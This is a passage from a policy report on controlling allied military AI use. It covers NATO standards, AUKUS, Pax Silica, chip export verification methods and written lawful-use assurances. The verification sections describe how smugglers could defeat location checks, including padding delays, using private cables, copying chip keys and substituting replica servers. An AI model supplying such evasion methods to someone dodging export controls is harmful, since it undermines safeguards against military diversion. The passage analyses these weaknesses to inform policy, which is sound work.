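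Experts from member countries draft each NATO standard, and governments decide whether to ratify it. Under the procedure NATO described in 1997, several countries, but not necessarily all, had to ratify a standard before NATO issued it. Each government then had to put the standard into its own orders and purchases. NATO could encourage this, report on each country's progress and look for problems during exercises, but it could not compel any government to act. NATO still relies largely on encouragement, through the process in which allies plan their forces together, and it keeps a database of which countries have ratified each standard.

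Standards can cover more than equipment. *NATO Standardization Documents Development Process* (Cristofari and Schmaglowski, 2018) describes operational standards, which deal with concepts and organisation. NATO could therefore, in principle, write a standard that requires an officer to approve each target an AI system suggests and specifies how every member's software should record the approval. Nothing NATO has published suggests that it has done so.

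### NATO's principles and its unfinished certificate

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Three of them concern human control or the law. Lawfulness requires AI to comply with national and international law, including the laws of war. Responsibility and accountability requires that "clear human responsibility" apply. Governability requires systems to allow "appropriate human-machine interaction" and to let people switch them off if they behave unexpectedly.

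These commitments are real but leave countries a lot of discretion. An army could let one officer approve 50 targets with a single click and still argue that a human was responsible and that the interaction was appropriate. The lawfulness principle repeats obligations that armies already have and doesn't require a legal review (a check by lawyers that a weapon or its use complies with the law) at any particular stage. The strategy also lets each country do its own checking.

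In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and AI Review Board to make the principles more practical. It first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for companies and institutions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the deadline as the end of 2023.

Nearly three years after that deadline, there is no public sign that anyone is using the certificate. NATO's own timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but no result. *Encoded Bias*, McDermid's 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, also describes the certification framework as still in development. NATO seems unlikely to have finished it in secret, since the document was meant to be "user-friendly" for industry.

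The certificate would have limits even if it were available now. According to NATO's description of the board, the certificate will be a process standard, which checks how people build and manage a system, for example whether they assessed the risks and kept the test results. It would not normally set a maximum share of wrongly identified targets. NATO's own bodies, which have a version of the Maven targeting system, would have to comply. Member countries could choose whether to use the standard, so the same software might need a certificate at a NATO headquarters but not at an American one. The board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

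For now, NATO has no common pass mark for responsible use of AI, and the people in charge of its own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. NATO's revised 2024 strategy promised more standards, assessment templates and an alliance-wide system for testing AI. NATO already has some places to test AI. Its start-up accelerator had 182 affiliated test centres by March 2024, and a range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026.

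A 2026 paper from NATO's science organisation, which McDermid discusses, proposes a way of scoring systems against the six principles. The same organisation released a study of meaningful human control in January, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Both are research and place no obligations on armies.

The principles may have more effect on start-ups looking for money. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) uses them to guide the fund's investments. The fund has €1 billion, which matters to a young drone company but gives NATO no leverage over frontier model developers.

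### AI testing under AUKUS

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, is smaller than NATO and has gone further in joining its members' systems. Its best-known project will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. A second part, Pillar II, covers AI, undersea drones and other technology.

The three countries have mostly developed common methods through trials. In October 2024 operators in the United States and at Jervis Bay in Australia controlled uncrewed vehicles off each other's coasts, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In July 2025 an Australian patrol aircraft used jointly developed AI to search data from all three countries' sonar buoys for submarines. At a British army exercise in March 2026, a shared command hub passed mission and sensor data between the three forces in near real time.

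A British defence minister told Parliament that a joint project on "resilient" AI and autonomy aims to let the AUKUS partners carry out complex operations with greater trust in their systems (Pollard (2026), in *AUKUS*, a written answer). Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, described the project's testing methods in Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*. She wanted a shared pipeline that could collect data, train a model, test it and adapt it to an unexpected threat in under ten hours, close to the fighting. That would be very useful against an enemy who keeps changing camouflage. It would also make any certificate issued before deployment go out of date quickly, because the model in use a day later might not be the one that passed the test.

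The most concrete work on standards is an AUKUS project, announced on 30 May 2026, to build equipment that Australia, the UK and the US can each fit to their undersea drones. Deliveries should start in 2027. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) lists "shared standards" and "common control systems" among the project's aims, and offensive equipment among the drones' possible payloads. The fact sheet contains no requirement for human control or legal review.

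Elsewhere, the AUKUS partners refer to law in general terms. The UK Government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* (2024) promised to field AI "while adhering to international law". The Australian Department of Defence's current page on AUKUS trials has one sentence on legal obligations, under the heading for hypersonic missiles. None of these statements sets a test that a system could fail. Stricter rules may exist but be unpublished. The official who runs Pillar II in Australia told companies in June that much of it is classified (Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026)).

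The same briefing shows how standards become more important when other controls are removed. The three countries have largely stopped requiring export licences for defence trade among themselves. Some 620 Australian organisations have registered to use the exemption, although a list of excluded technologies still needs licences. Suppliers that can now export without a government's permission may still need its approval to connect to its systems. Companies and officials have repeatedly named cyber-security accreditation as one of the more pressing obstacles, and the three governments hope to agree on practical fixes by the end of 2026.

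### Pax Silica

NATO and AUKUS are military arrangements whose members share equipment and plans. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains, is an economic arrangement, but it includes several countries that control chokepoints. Ariga proposes using the coalition for military safeguards, so its texts are worth reading closely.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The counts are consistent if ITIF left out Taiwan. Canada and Mexico are not members. The Netherlands attended the first summit but was not among the first signatories. The European Commission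 signed on behalf of the whole EU on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

At that month's summit in Washington, 35 countries signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The table compares the two.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 25 by August 2026 | 35 |
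| Main subject | Secure supply chains, from minerals to frontier models | Growth of AI industries and joint exports |
| Military use of AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safety testing | Calls "trustworthy systems" essential, without defining them or requiring a test | No required tests; companies should be able to "test, deploy, and scale" AI |
| Regulation of AI | Nothing | Support for "pro-innovation" and "pro-growth" rules |

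The Declaration is non-binding (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). The signatories of the joint statement make similarly soft commitments, using the verbs "support", "aim" and "plan".

The Declaration has also become milder. The December text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, cited President Trump's call for a new economic diplomacy and asked members to build "only" trusted networks, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". A later version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, on a Lithuanian government website, leaves out all of this and replaces "coercive dependencies" with "excessive dependencies". Governments that trade heavily with China presumably find the milder wording easier to sign. The revision also suggests that members can get the text changed, at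 least when the change reduces their commitments.

Compulsory safety tests would require more of them. Neither text forbids such tests, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the joint statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. A Dutch or Korean official who wanted to make access to shared computing depend on a safety test would have to explain how that fits with a text their partners had just signed.

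Pax Silica has so far produced little to which such a condition could be attached. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results by the second half of 2026. They include a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise port and customs systems, starting in Panama. An AI industrial park in the Philippines and an investment fund involving Japanese, Singaporean and Emirati investors still need firm commitments. If members ever share a large data centre or buy AI systems together, they could make access depend on meeting a technical standard, but for now they have no shared resource from which to exclude anyone.

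### Who gains from a common standard

A small country has the most influence over a standard before anyone has built systems to it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* argues that clear national rules on autonomous weapons would help Australia shape AUKUS standards. It also recommends an independent review of high-risk systems before Australian forces adopt them. The undersea project is a good opportunity for Australia because the partners were still finalising the list of equipment in June. Adding a field for the approving officer's name to a message format would be far easier now than after three navies had written their software. Because the change is easy to make now, Australia might secure it by having a good draft ready, without threatening anyone.

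Ariga cautions that forces that build their AI around American platforms also take on American software updates, test methods and technical baselines. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for its forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of public release. If a developer releases a model on 1 March and an ally's lawyers and engineers need 90 days to review it, American units would have it by 31 March, but the ally would not finish its review until 30 May, when a newer version may already be out. The ally could use a model it has not checked, or run an older one that may not work with the shared tools. Ariga warns that allies could end up using systems that have not passed the safeguards they support in public.

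American export policy encourages this kind of dependence. A 2025 executive order created an AI Exports Program to sell "full-stack" packages abroad, which combine cloud infrastructure, data pipelines, models and applications. The buyer gets parts that already work together, which helps a ministry with few engineers, but it also gets the seller's interfaces and update schedule. Replacing only the model later may mean rebuilding its connections to everything else, so the seller's technical choices become the buyer's standards without approval from a standards committee. With an open standard, the buyer could replace one supplier's model with another that used the same interface.

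The United States Studies Centre points out, however, that allies sharing a common picture of the battlefield would each keep control of their own policy. A British officer looking at a shared map can still refuse to fire. But if an American model ranked the targets on that map, the officer had no say in the ranking.

### One requirement from the committee to the field

Suppose several NATO members want every AI targeting recommendation logged. They draft a standard with nine fields: the time, the model and its version, the data it used, the target, the model's confidence, the officer's identity, the decision, the time of the decision and a serial number. Even after enough governments ratify the standard and NATO issues it, an army has to log these recommendations only if its own government orders it to.

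A defence ministry then buys a targeting system under a contract that requires compliance with the standard. The supplier will not be paid if the system fails the acceptance test, in which the ministry's engineers run 1,000 simulated recommendations and check that the log contains 1,000 complete entries with matching times and serial numbers. If the supplier sells to several NATO armies, it will probably build the log into every copy, including those for countries that never ratified the standard.

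In the field, the constraint is likely to be bandwidth rather than storage. If a headquarters receives 5,000 recommendations a day at 2 kilobytes each, the text totals 10 megabytes. Adding a 5-megabyte image to each would raise the daily total to 25 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send over a radio link of one megabit per second. A sensible standard would therefore let units keep the images locally and send only the text.

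Allies could also automate part of the rule's enforcement. Their shared server could reject any target without a valid serial number from a log, just as it rejects a message with no coordinates. A unit that switched off its logging could then pass AI-generated targets to its allies only by typing them in by hand, as though a person had found them. It could still strike those targets with its own weapons.

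The log would show who approved a strike and how long they took. If an officer approved 80 targets in 20 minutes, a reader could work out that each took an average of 15 seconds, but not whether the officer had examined the evidence or just pressed the button. Allies might not see the log at all, because a standard that sets the format of records does not require an army to share them.

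## How a supplier can check that its conditions are kept

A supplier of chips or cloud services cannot punish a breach of its conditions if it never hears about the breach. It needs assurance, meaning evidence that the recipient is keeping the conditions. Diplomats also call a written promise an "assurance". Turkey gave Canada such a promise about Canadian drone cameras, but Canada learned only from a photograph of wreckage that Turkey had not kept it.

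Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi buys 1,000 chips under a licence that bars armed forces from using them. The supplier may want to know where the chips are, who uses them, what they compute, and what people do with the results. An inspector can count the chips. The customer list shows who pays for them, though a logistics firm on the list may be working for the army. Meters in the data centre measure how heavily the chips are used. Nothing in the building shows whether an officer used the output to plan deliveries or to pick targets, so the supplier can't check there whether officers followed a rule that a person must approve each strike.

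### Ten methods and their ratings

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The paper was written for BIS, the American export-licensing agency. Because BIS has a small budget and old computer systems, Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that exporters or private auditors could carry out. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no scheme for doing so exists yet.

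| Method | What it checks | What happens | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | A reviewer traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Location | Inspectors visit and match serial numbers | High | Invasive |
| Remote video | Location | Inspectors watch the racks through secure cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
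| Video walkthrough | Location | Staff carry a camera wherever a remote auditor tells them to | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return | Location | The owner sends in particular chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Response delay | Location | A server at a known place times the chip's reply | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | User | The exporter looks into the buyer's owners, directors and affiliates | Medium | Not invasive |
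| Audit of customer checks | User | An independent reviewer confirms that the exporter did this properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business check | Use | An auditor compares the stated use with the buyer's known business | Low | Not invasive |
| Computing audit | Use | A cloud company adds up the computing each customer received | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A method is rated "high" if state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and professional smuggling brokers would all find it hard to evade. It is rated "medium" if a sophisticated buyer has ways around it, and "low" if a moderately resourced buyer can defeat it alone. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

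All three high ratings went to methods that check location. Of the two methods for checking use, one compares paperwork and the other measures a quantity, so neither observes actual use.

In a random return, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip that is secretly in another country would probably arrive late or not at all. If 100 of the 1,000 chips in Abu Dhabi were missing, 20 random requests would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten were missing, the chance would be about 18%. The method is therefore much better at detecting large-scale smuggling than the loss of a few chips, though a few may be enough for an army.

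*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges timed replies more robust than posted chips, video or inventory software. It recommends using timed replies for routine monitoring and following up suspicious results with physical inspections. CSET thinks this would produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that their supporters have mostly neglected.

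### Measuring distance with a delay

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which lets it sign messages in a way no other chip can. To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a short message and times the signed reply to estimate the chip's distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an influential early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

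A supplier can check where a chip is by timing its reply to a landmark server, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose a licence allows a chip to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets its reply after 2 milliseconds. That is enough time for a signal to travel 200 kilometres each way through fibre, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 even in a vacuum, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

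If a chip took 30 milliseconds to reply, inspectors couldn't tell whether it was in Shenzhen or in Johor on a slow network. A short delay can rule out a distant location, but a long delay is only a reason to investigate further.

Smugglers can exploit this by adding delay to blur a chip's position, although that invites suspicion, or by using private, unusually direct cables to make a distant chip look closer. If ordinary traffic from Shenzhen took 45 milliseconds and the verifier questioned only replies slower than 40, a chip there that replied in 28 over a private line would pass. A limit based strictly on the speed of light would catch it, though it would also flag more chips that are where they should be but have bad connections.

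Location is also harder to verify near borders. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could still be on the Chinese side. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmark servers near high-risk borders.

Copying the chip's key would deceive the supplier more completely. A smuggler who extracted the key could load it onto an ordinary computer in Johor, which could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security problem.

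The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. However, it works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot track chips in transit. To do that, American investigators hid tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to reach China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

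A military network is also likely to be isolated from the internet, so chips on it would not respond to a supplier's remote checks. If the supplier treated a missing response as a breach, it would flag a friendly army that put licensed chips on its most secure network in the same way as a smuggler.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has built much of the necessary technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described the location feature as an optional update that uses the chips' security functions and time delays. It should appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite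 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia has confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip is in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that customers install the software themselves. It helps an honest company keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler won't install it.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose inspections or statements from companies instead of timed replies.

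The chip industry's trade association opposed the requirement that month as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, but never in writing, that it could meet the requirement. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this.

The wording of the Chip Security Act leaves room for weak enforcement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day. A version Huizenga (2026) drafted in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill begins with an official assessment of possible mechanisms.

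The Chip Security Act was close to passing in December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The bill that lawmakers then introduced includes language from the act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). If the final law keeps the one-year deadline, compulsory checks could begin around the end of 2027.

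Foster plans to go further with a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A government could then cut off chips already sold, much as it can cut off a cloud service.

Buyers would also notice if their chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. When China summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the security of its H20 chips, the official statement cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, according to Fortune (2025). The Chinese government has its own reasons to discourage companies from using American chips, but a friendly defence ministry might also hesitate to rely on chips that Washington could switch off.

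### Replica servers and undeclared buildings

Inspecting servers in person avoids the problems of timing signals, but it works only if the inspector can tell real servers from replicas. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a large American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. One was an executive and another was a senior employee. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the conspirators shipped the real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas in the manufacturer's packaging, with serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

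These are allegations, but they describe an obvious weakness, which is that reading serial numbers off stickers doesn't confirm that the chips are genuine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming beforehand who will be present, looking for tampered labels and checking that the equipment runs. Better still, inspectors could switch on a sample of chips and check that each returns a digitally signed reply, which a plastic replica cannot produce. This takes more time, and the "high" rating for inspections depends heavily on what inspectors do on site.

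BIS also has incomplete records to check against. Export filings show how many chips went to a company over the years, but not how many should be in a particular building today. American rules usually do not require the owner to keep an inventory of the chips in each building.

Inspectors can only visit buildings they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate what an outsider could find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the data centres for only 15% of the chips. It searched only for the largest sites, so a wider search would find more. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 760 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November rule on remote access, would draw less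 than a tenth of that power and could fit inside an ordinary office building.

### Who the user is

Knowing where a chip is does little to show who controls it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. The chip's timed reply to a location check would be the same in both cases.

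Exporters mostly rely on documents to identify the user. They now usually collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation and accounts. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald would add the full chain of owners, the main shareholders and directors, and a signed statement that the chips are not for military use. Commercial software can compare these names with sanctions lists and company registers. It can find a listed parent company two or three layers up, but only if someone has entered that company correctly in a database.

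The check happens once, before the sale. Nvidia sells some chips through distributors, who sell to smaller resellers, who sell to customers Nvidia may never meet. An American seller is liable for what a reseller does only if the seller knew about the diversion. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security requires sellers to ask questions when they see warning signs, such as an order far larger than the buyer could need, and forbids them to avoid information deliberately.

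Cloud companies are better placed to check, because they deal with their customers every month. The H200 rule makes use of this by requiring the exporter to list certain remote users. But an army can hide by renting through a contractor with a real civilian business, because the account will correctly name the contractor without showing that the army is the user.

### What a total reveals

A cloud company can also measure how much computing each customer uses. In the audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, it would multiply four numbers for each job:

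operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips

The company would then add up each customer's jobs, compare the result with the bills, and report to BIS or an auditor twice a year. If it cannot measure the share of its computing capacity in use, it can assume a typical figure or estimate one from electricity consumption.

An H200 chip can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A customer who rents 100 of them for 30 days and runs them at 40% of that speed performs about 2 × 10²³ operations in total. A supplier can use this total to check whether the customer has exceeded a limit, provided that the customer hasn't spread the work over several cloud companies. To catch that, the companies would have to share records, as banks do to detect fraud.

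A supplier cannot tell from the figure whether the purpose is military, because targeting needs so little computing. The customer might secretly run a targeting assistant that handles 5,000 recommendations a day and processes 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs roughly 200 billion operations per token. Over 30 days the assistant would use about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.15% of the customer's total. The rest could be an online shop's chatbot. Even if the army used all 100 chips, the total would look the same as a busy shop's.

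Avellar and Grunewald similarly point out that developers of weapons of mass destruction may not need exceptional amounts of computing. Their line-of-business check might catch a small laboratory that suddenly rents thousands of chips, but not a defence contractor posing as a software company of the right size.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware-based methods and rates how close each is to use. Billing records are ready now. Software that examines electricity use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried to fool the software. A tamper-resistant counter inside the chip would be harder to fool, but Ansari cites an estimate that one would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would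 take four more years before enough chips contained it. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software.

Much of this research aims to detect the training of dangerous new models, which takes thousands of chips working together for months, rather than to check on an army. Scher and Thiergart, for example, favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group, which would obstruct a large training run but still let a finished model answer questions. Staff officers who use a targeting assistant are asking questions of a finished model, which this design deliberately permits.

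### G42's plan to monitor itself

The United Arab Emirates has offered the most ambitious scheme for reassuring an American supplier. After the country joined Pax Silica in January 2026, G42 said it intended to build an "assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centres. The framework would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 would also use cryptography for what it calls "token-level tracking" of computing. It hopes other Pax Silica members will copy the design.

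The chips would run inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which the company developed with guidance from the American and Emirati governments. Its security measures are fairly standard: controlled entry, staff screening, constant logging, and separation of the regulated chips from other systems. These measures make theft and casual misuse harder, and an auditor could review the logs.

It is unclear how much of this exists. G42 describes the secure environment in the present tense, but describes the wider framework and the token tracking only as intentions. Avellar and Grunewald still listed the framework as under development in the summer of 2026. G42's announcement mentions no test results, completion date or outside auditor.

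The lack of an independent auditor is the most important gap. G42 would collect the evidence of its own compliance, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers for location checks, to avoid this kind of conflict of interest. The case for an independent body is even stronger for records of use.

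Even a perfect version of G42's system would check only whether a use is "authorised", which depends on the licence. The announcement does not mention armed forces. If the licence allowed the Emirati army to use the chips, the system could count every token of a targeting assistant and correctly report the use as authorised.

### Checking the software instead of the user

A supplier might monitor military conduct more closely by checking which software the chips run. Some advanced chips have a protected mode, known as confidential computing, that can produce cryptographic proof of which software is running without revealing the data. Scher and Thiergart discuss this as a way for rival governments to test each other's models. A supplier could adapt it to confirm, without seeing any targets, that an army is running the version of a targeting program that requires an officer's approval.

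This is the most promising technical way to check an operational guardrail, though no government is known to have tried it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a well-resourced state that wanted to cheat. As with other guardrails, officers could also use another model or approve everything without reading it. The same protected mode can hide a customer's work from the cloud company, so a supplier that encourages its use may see less of what else the customer is doing.

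Scher and Thiergart also expect older methods, such as interviews and whistleblower protection, to work well. Microsoft's review of the Israeli unit, for example, began with such sources.

### A supercomputer in New Delhi

The United States once relied on people on site to check how an exported supercomputer was used. In 1987 it agreed to sell India a Cray for forecasting the monsoon. India had asked for the two-processor X-MP/24, but American officials worried that it could help design nuclear weapons and missiles or break codes, and they approved only the single-processor X-MP/14. According to accounts of the deal, its terms restricted the machine to weather and agricultural research and required Cray employees at the centre in New Delhi to control access and monitor its use.

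No public evidence suggests that India used the machine for weapons, but its use was unusually easy to supervise. A small group of known users ran much the same forecasting programs on one computer on a regular schedule, so a warhead simulation would have stood out. A server that runs a frontier model is harder to supervise because it may get thousands of unrelated questions an hour.

Staffing would also be a problem. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes about five employees once holidays are included. A hundred data centres would need about 500 employees, all of whom would have to understand what they were looking at. Armies do admit suppliers' engineers to maintain complicated systems. Those engineers may see a lot, but secrecy rules would normally stop them from telling another government about it.

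The restrictions also pushed India to build its own supercomputers. The United States would not sell a comparable machine to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on terms India would accept. In 1988 the Indian government set up a centre to develop them, and the centre unveiled its first, PARAM 8000, in 1991. Intrusive checks make a condition more burdensome for the recipient, which is then more likely to refuse it or seek an alternative.

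### Written promises about lawful use

In February 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 20 required governments that received American-funded weapons to promise in writing that they would use them in line with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. They also had to promise not to arbitrarily obstruct humanitarian aid that the United States supported. Governments already in armed conflicts had 45 days to sign, or transfers to them would pause.

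That May, the State and Defense Departments reported to Congress on seven such governments, including Israel and Ukraine. They found it "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with that law or with best practice for protecting civilians. But they reached no firm conclusion about individual strikes, partly because Israel had not fully disclosed which weapons it had used. They judged all seven governments' promises credible and reliable enough for supplies to continue. The Trump administration cancelled the memorandum in February 2025.

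The promises were easier to get than to check. All seven governments signed. The United States supplied them with weapons they badly needed and had one of the world's best intelligence services to check on them, yet it could not, or would not, say whether a particular strike had broken the promise. Critics of the review suspected that the administration did not want a finding that would force it to stop deliveries to an ally. That is plausible, and better evidence would not remove that motive, but the lack of evidence made the decision much easier to avoid.

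AI would make such a review harder. Investigators can sometimes identify an American bomb from fragments in a crater, but the only trace of a model's recommendation may be an entry in the army's own log. A supplier that wanted to check whether officers really approve each strike would have to negotiate access to those logs before it delivered the chips or switched on the service. The agreement would have to cover who could read the logs and what would happen if the army refused to produce them after a strike went wrong.

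## Rules on military use of AI and who decides them

The operational guardrails on a military's use of AI can be rules, which work only if people obey them, or technical limits, which can also stop people who don't want to comply. A general promise to use weapons lawfully, like those the Biden administration collected, lets the military that makes it choose its own guardrails.

The table lists the main kinds of guardrail for an army that uses a frontier model to suggest targets.

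| Guardrail | In practice | Who can set it | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Lawyers check that the army can use a new weapon lawfully | Treaty, legislature, ministry | The army's lawyers, or a parliament that can demand the file |
| Testing before use | The system must pass stated tests | Legislature, ministry; a vendor for its own model | Testers and auditors who have the results |
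| Human approval of force | An officer must approve each strike | Treaty, legislature, ministry, commander; a vendor by contract | Officers in the room; investigators with the logs |
| Banned uses | No surveillance of the country's own citizens, for example | Treaty, legislature, ministry, commander; a vendor by contract | Insiders; a cloud company, if it can read the questions |
| Logging | The software records each suggestion and decision | Legislature, ministry, commander; a vendor in its software | Anyone who can compare the log with the strikes |
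| Built-in refusals | The model declines certain requests | The vendor, or a ministry that trains its own model | Users, if the model refuses; testers, if someone removes the refusal |

Almost everyone in the last column works for the army or needs its permission to look.

Guardrails also differ in who can remove them and how easily. A commander can require two approvals where the ministry requires one, but normally cannot drop the ministry's requirement. A minister can withdraw a ministry rule with a signature, but a legislature has to pass a new law to repeal a rule set by statute. A vendor's limit lasts only as long as the army keeps using that vendor's model.

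The best-known duty of legal review is in Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A language model that suggests targets may not count as a weapon, and an army may replace it within months, whereas a missile changes slowly enough for a review to stay valid for years.

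When a new model replaces an old one, testers also have to start again. To be 95% confident that a model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 realistic cases in a row without a mistake (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). For an error rate below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000.

When a refusal is built into a model, no inspector is required to enforce it. But whether the model refuses depends largely on the text of the request, so it may refuse a medical officer's question about nerve agents just as it would an attacker's.

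### American policy

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new types twice, before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

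The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Its senior-level reviews also do not cover systems like Maven, in which an officer selects the target and orders the attack. The Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it, though Congress has required it to report changes.

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set out its current approach in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The strategy makes delivery within 30 days of a model's public release a main criterion for buying it. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in a statute.

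Directive 3000.09 is not a statute. Hegseth did not mention it in the strategy, and it has its own waiver procedure, so the board may never act on it. Read literally, though, the board's power is broad enough to cover the directive.

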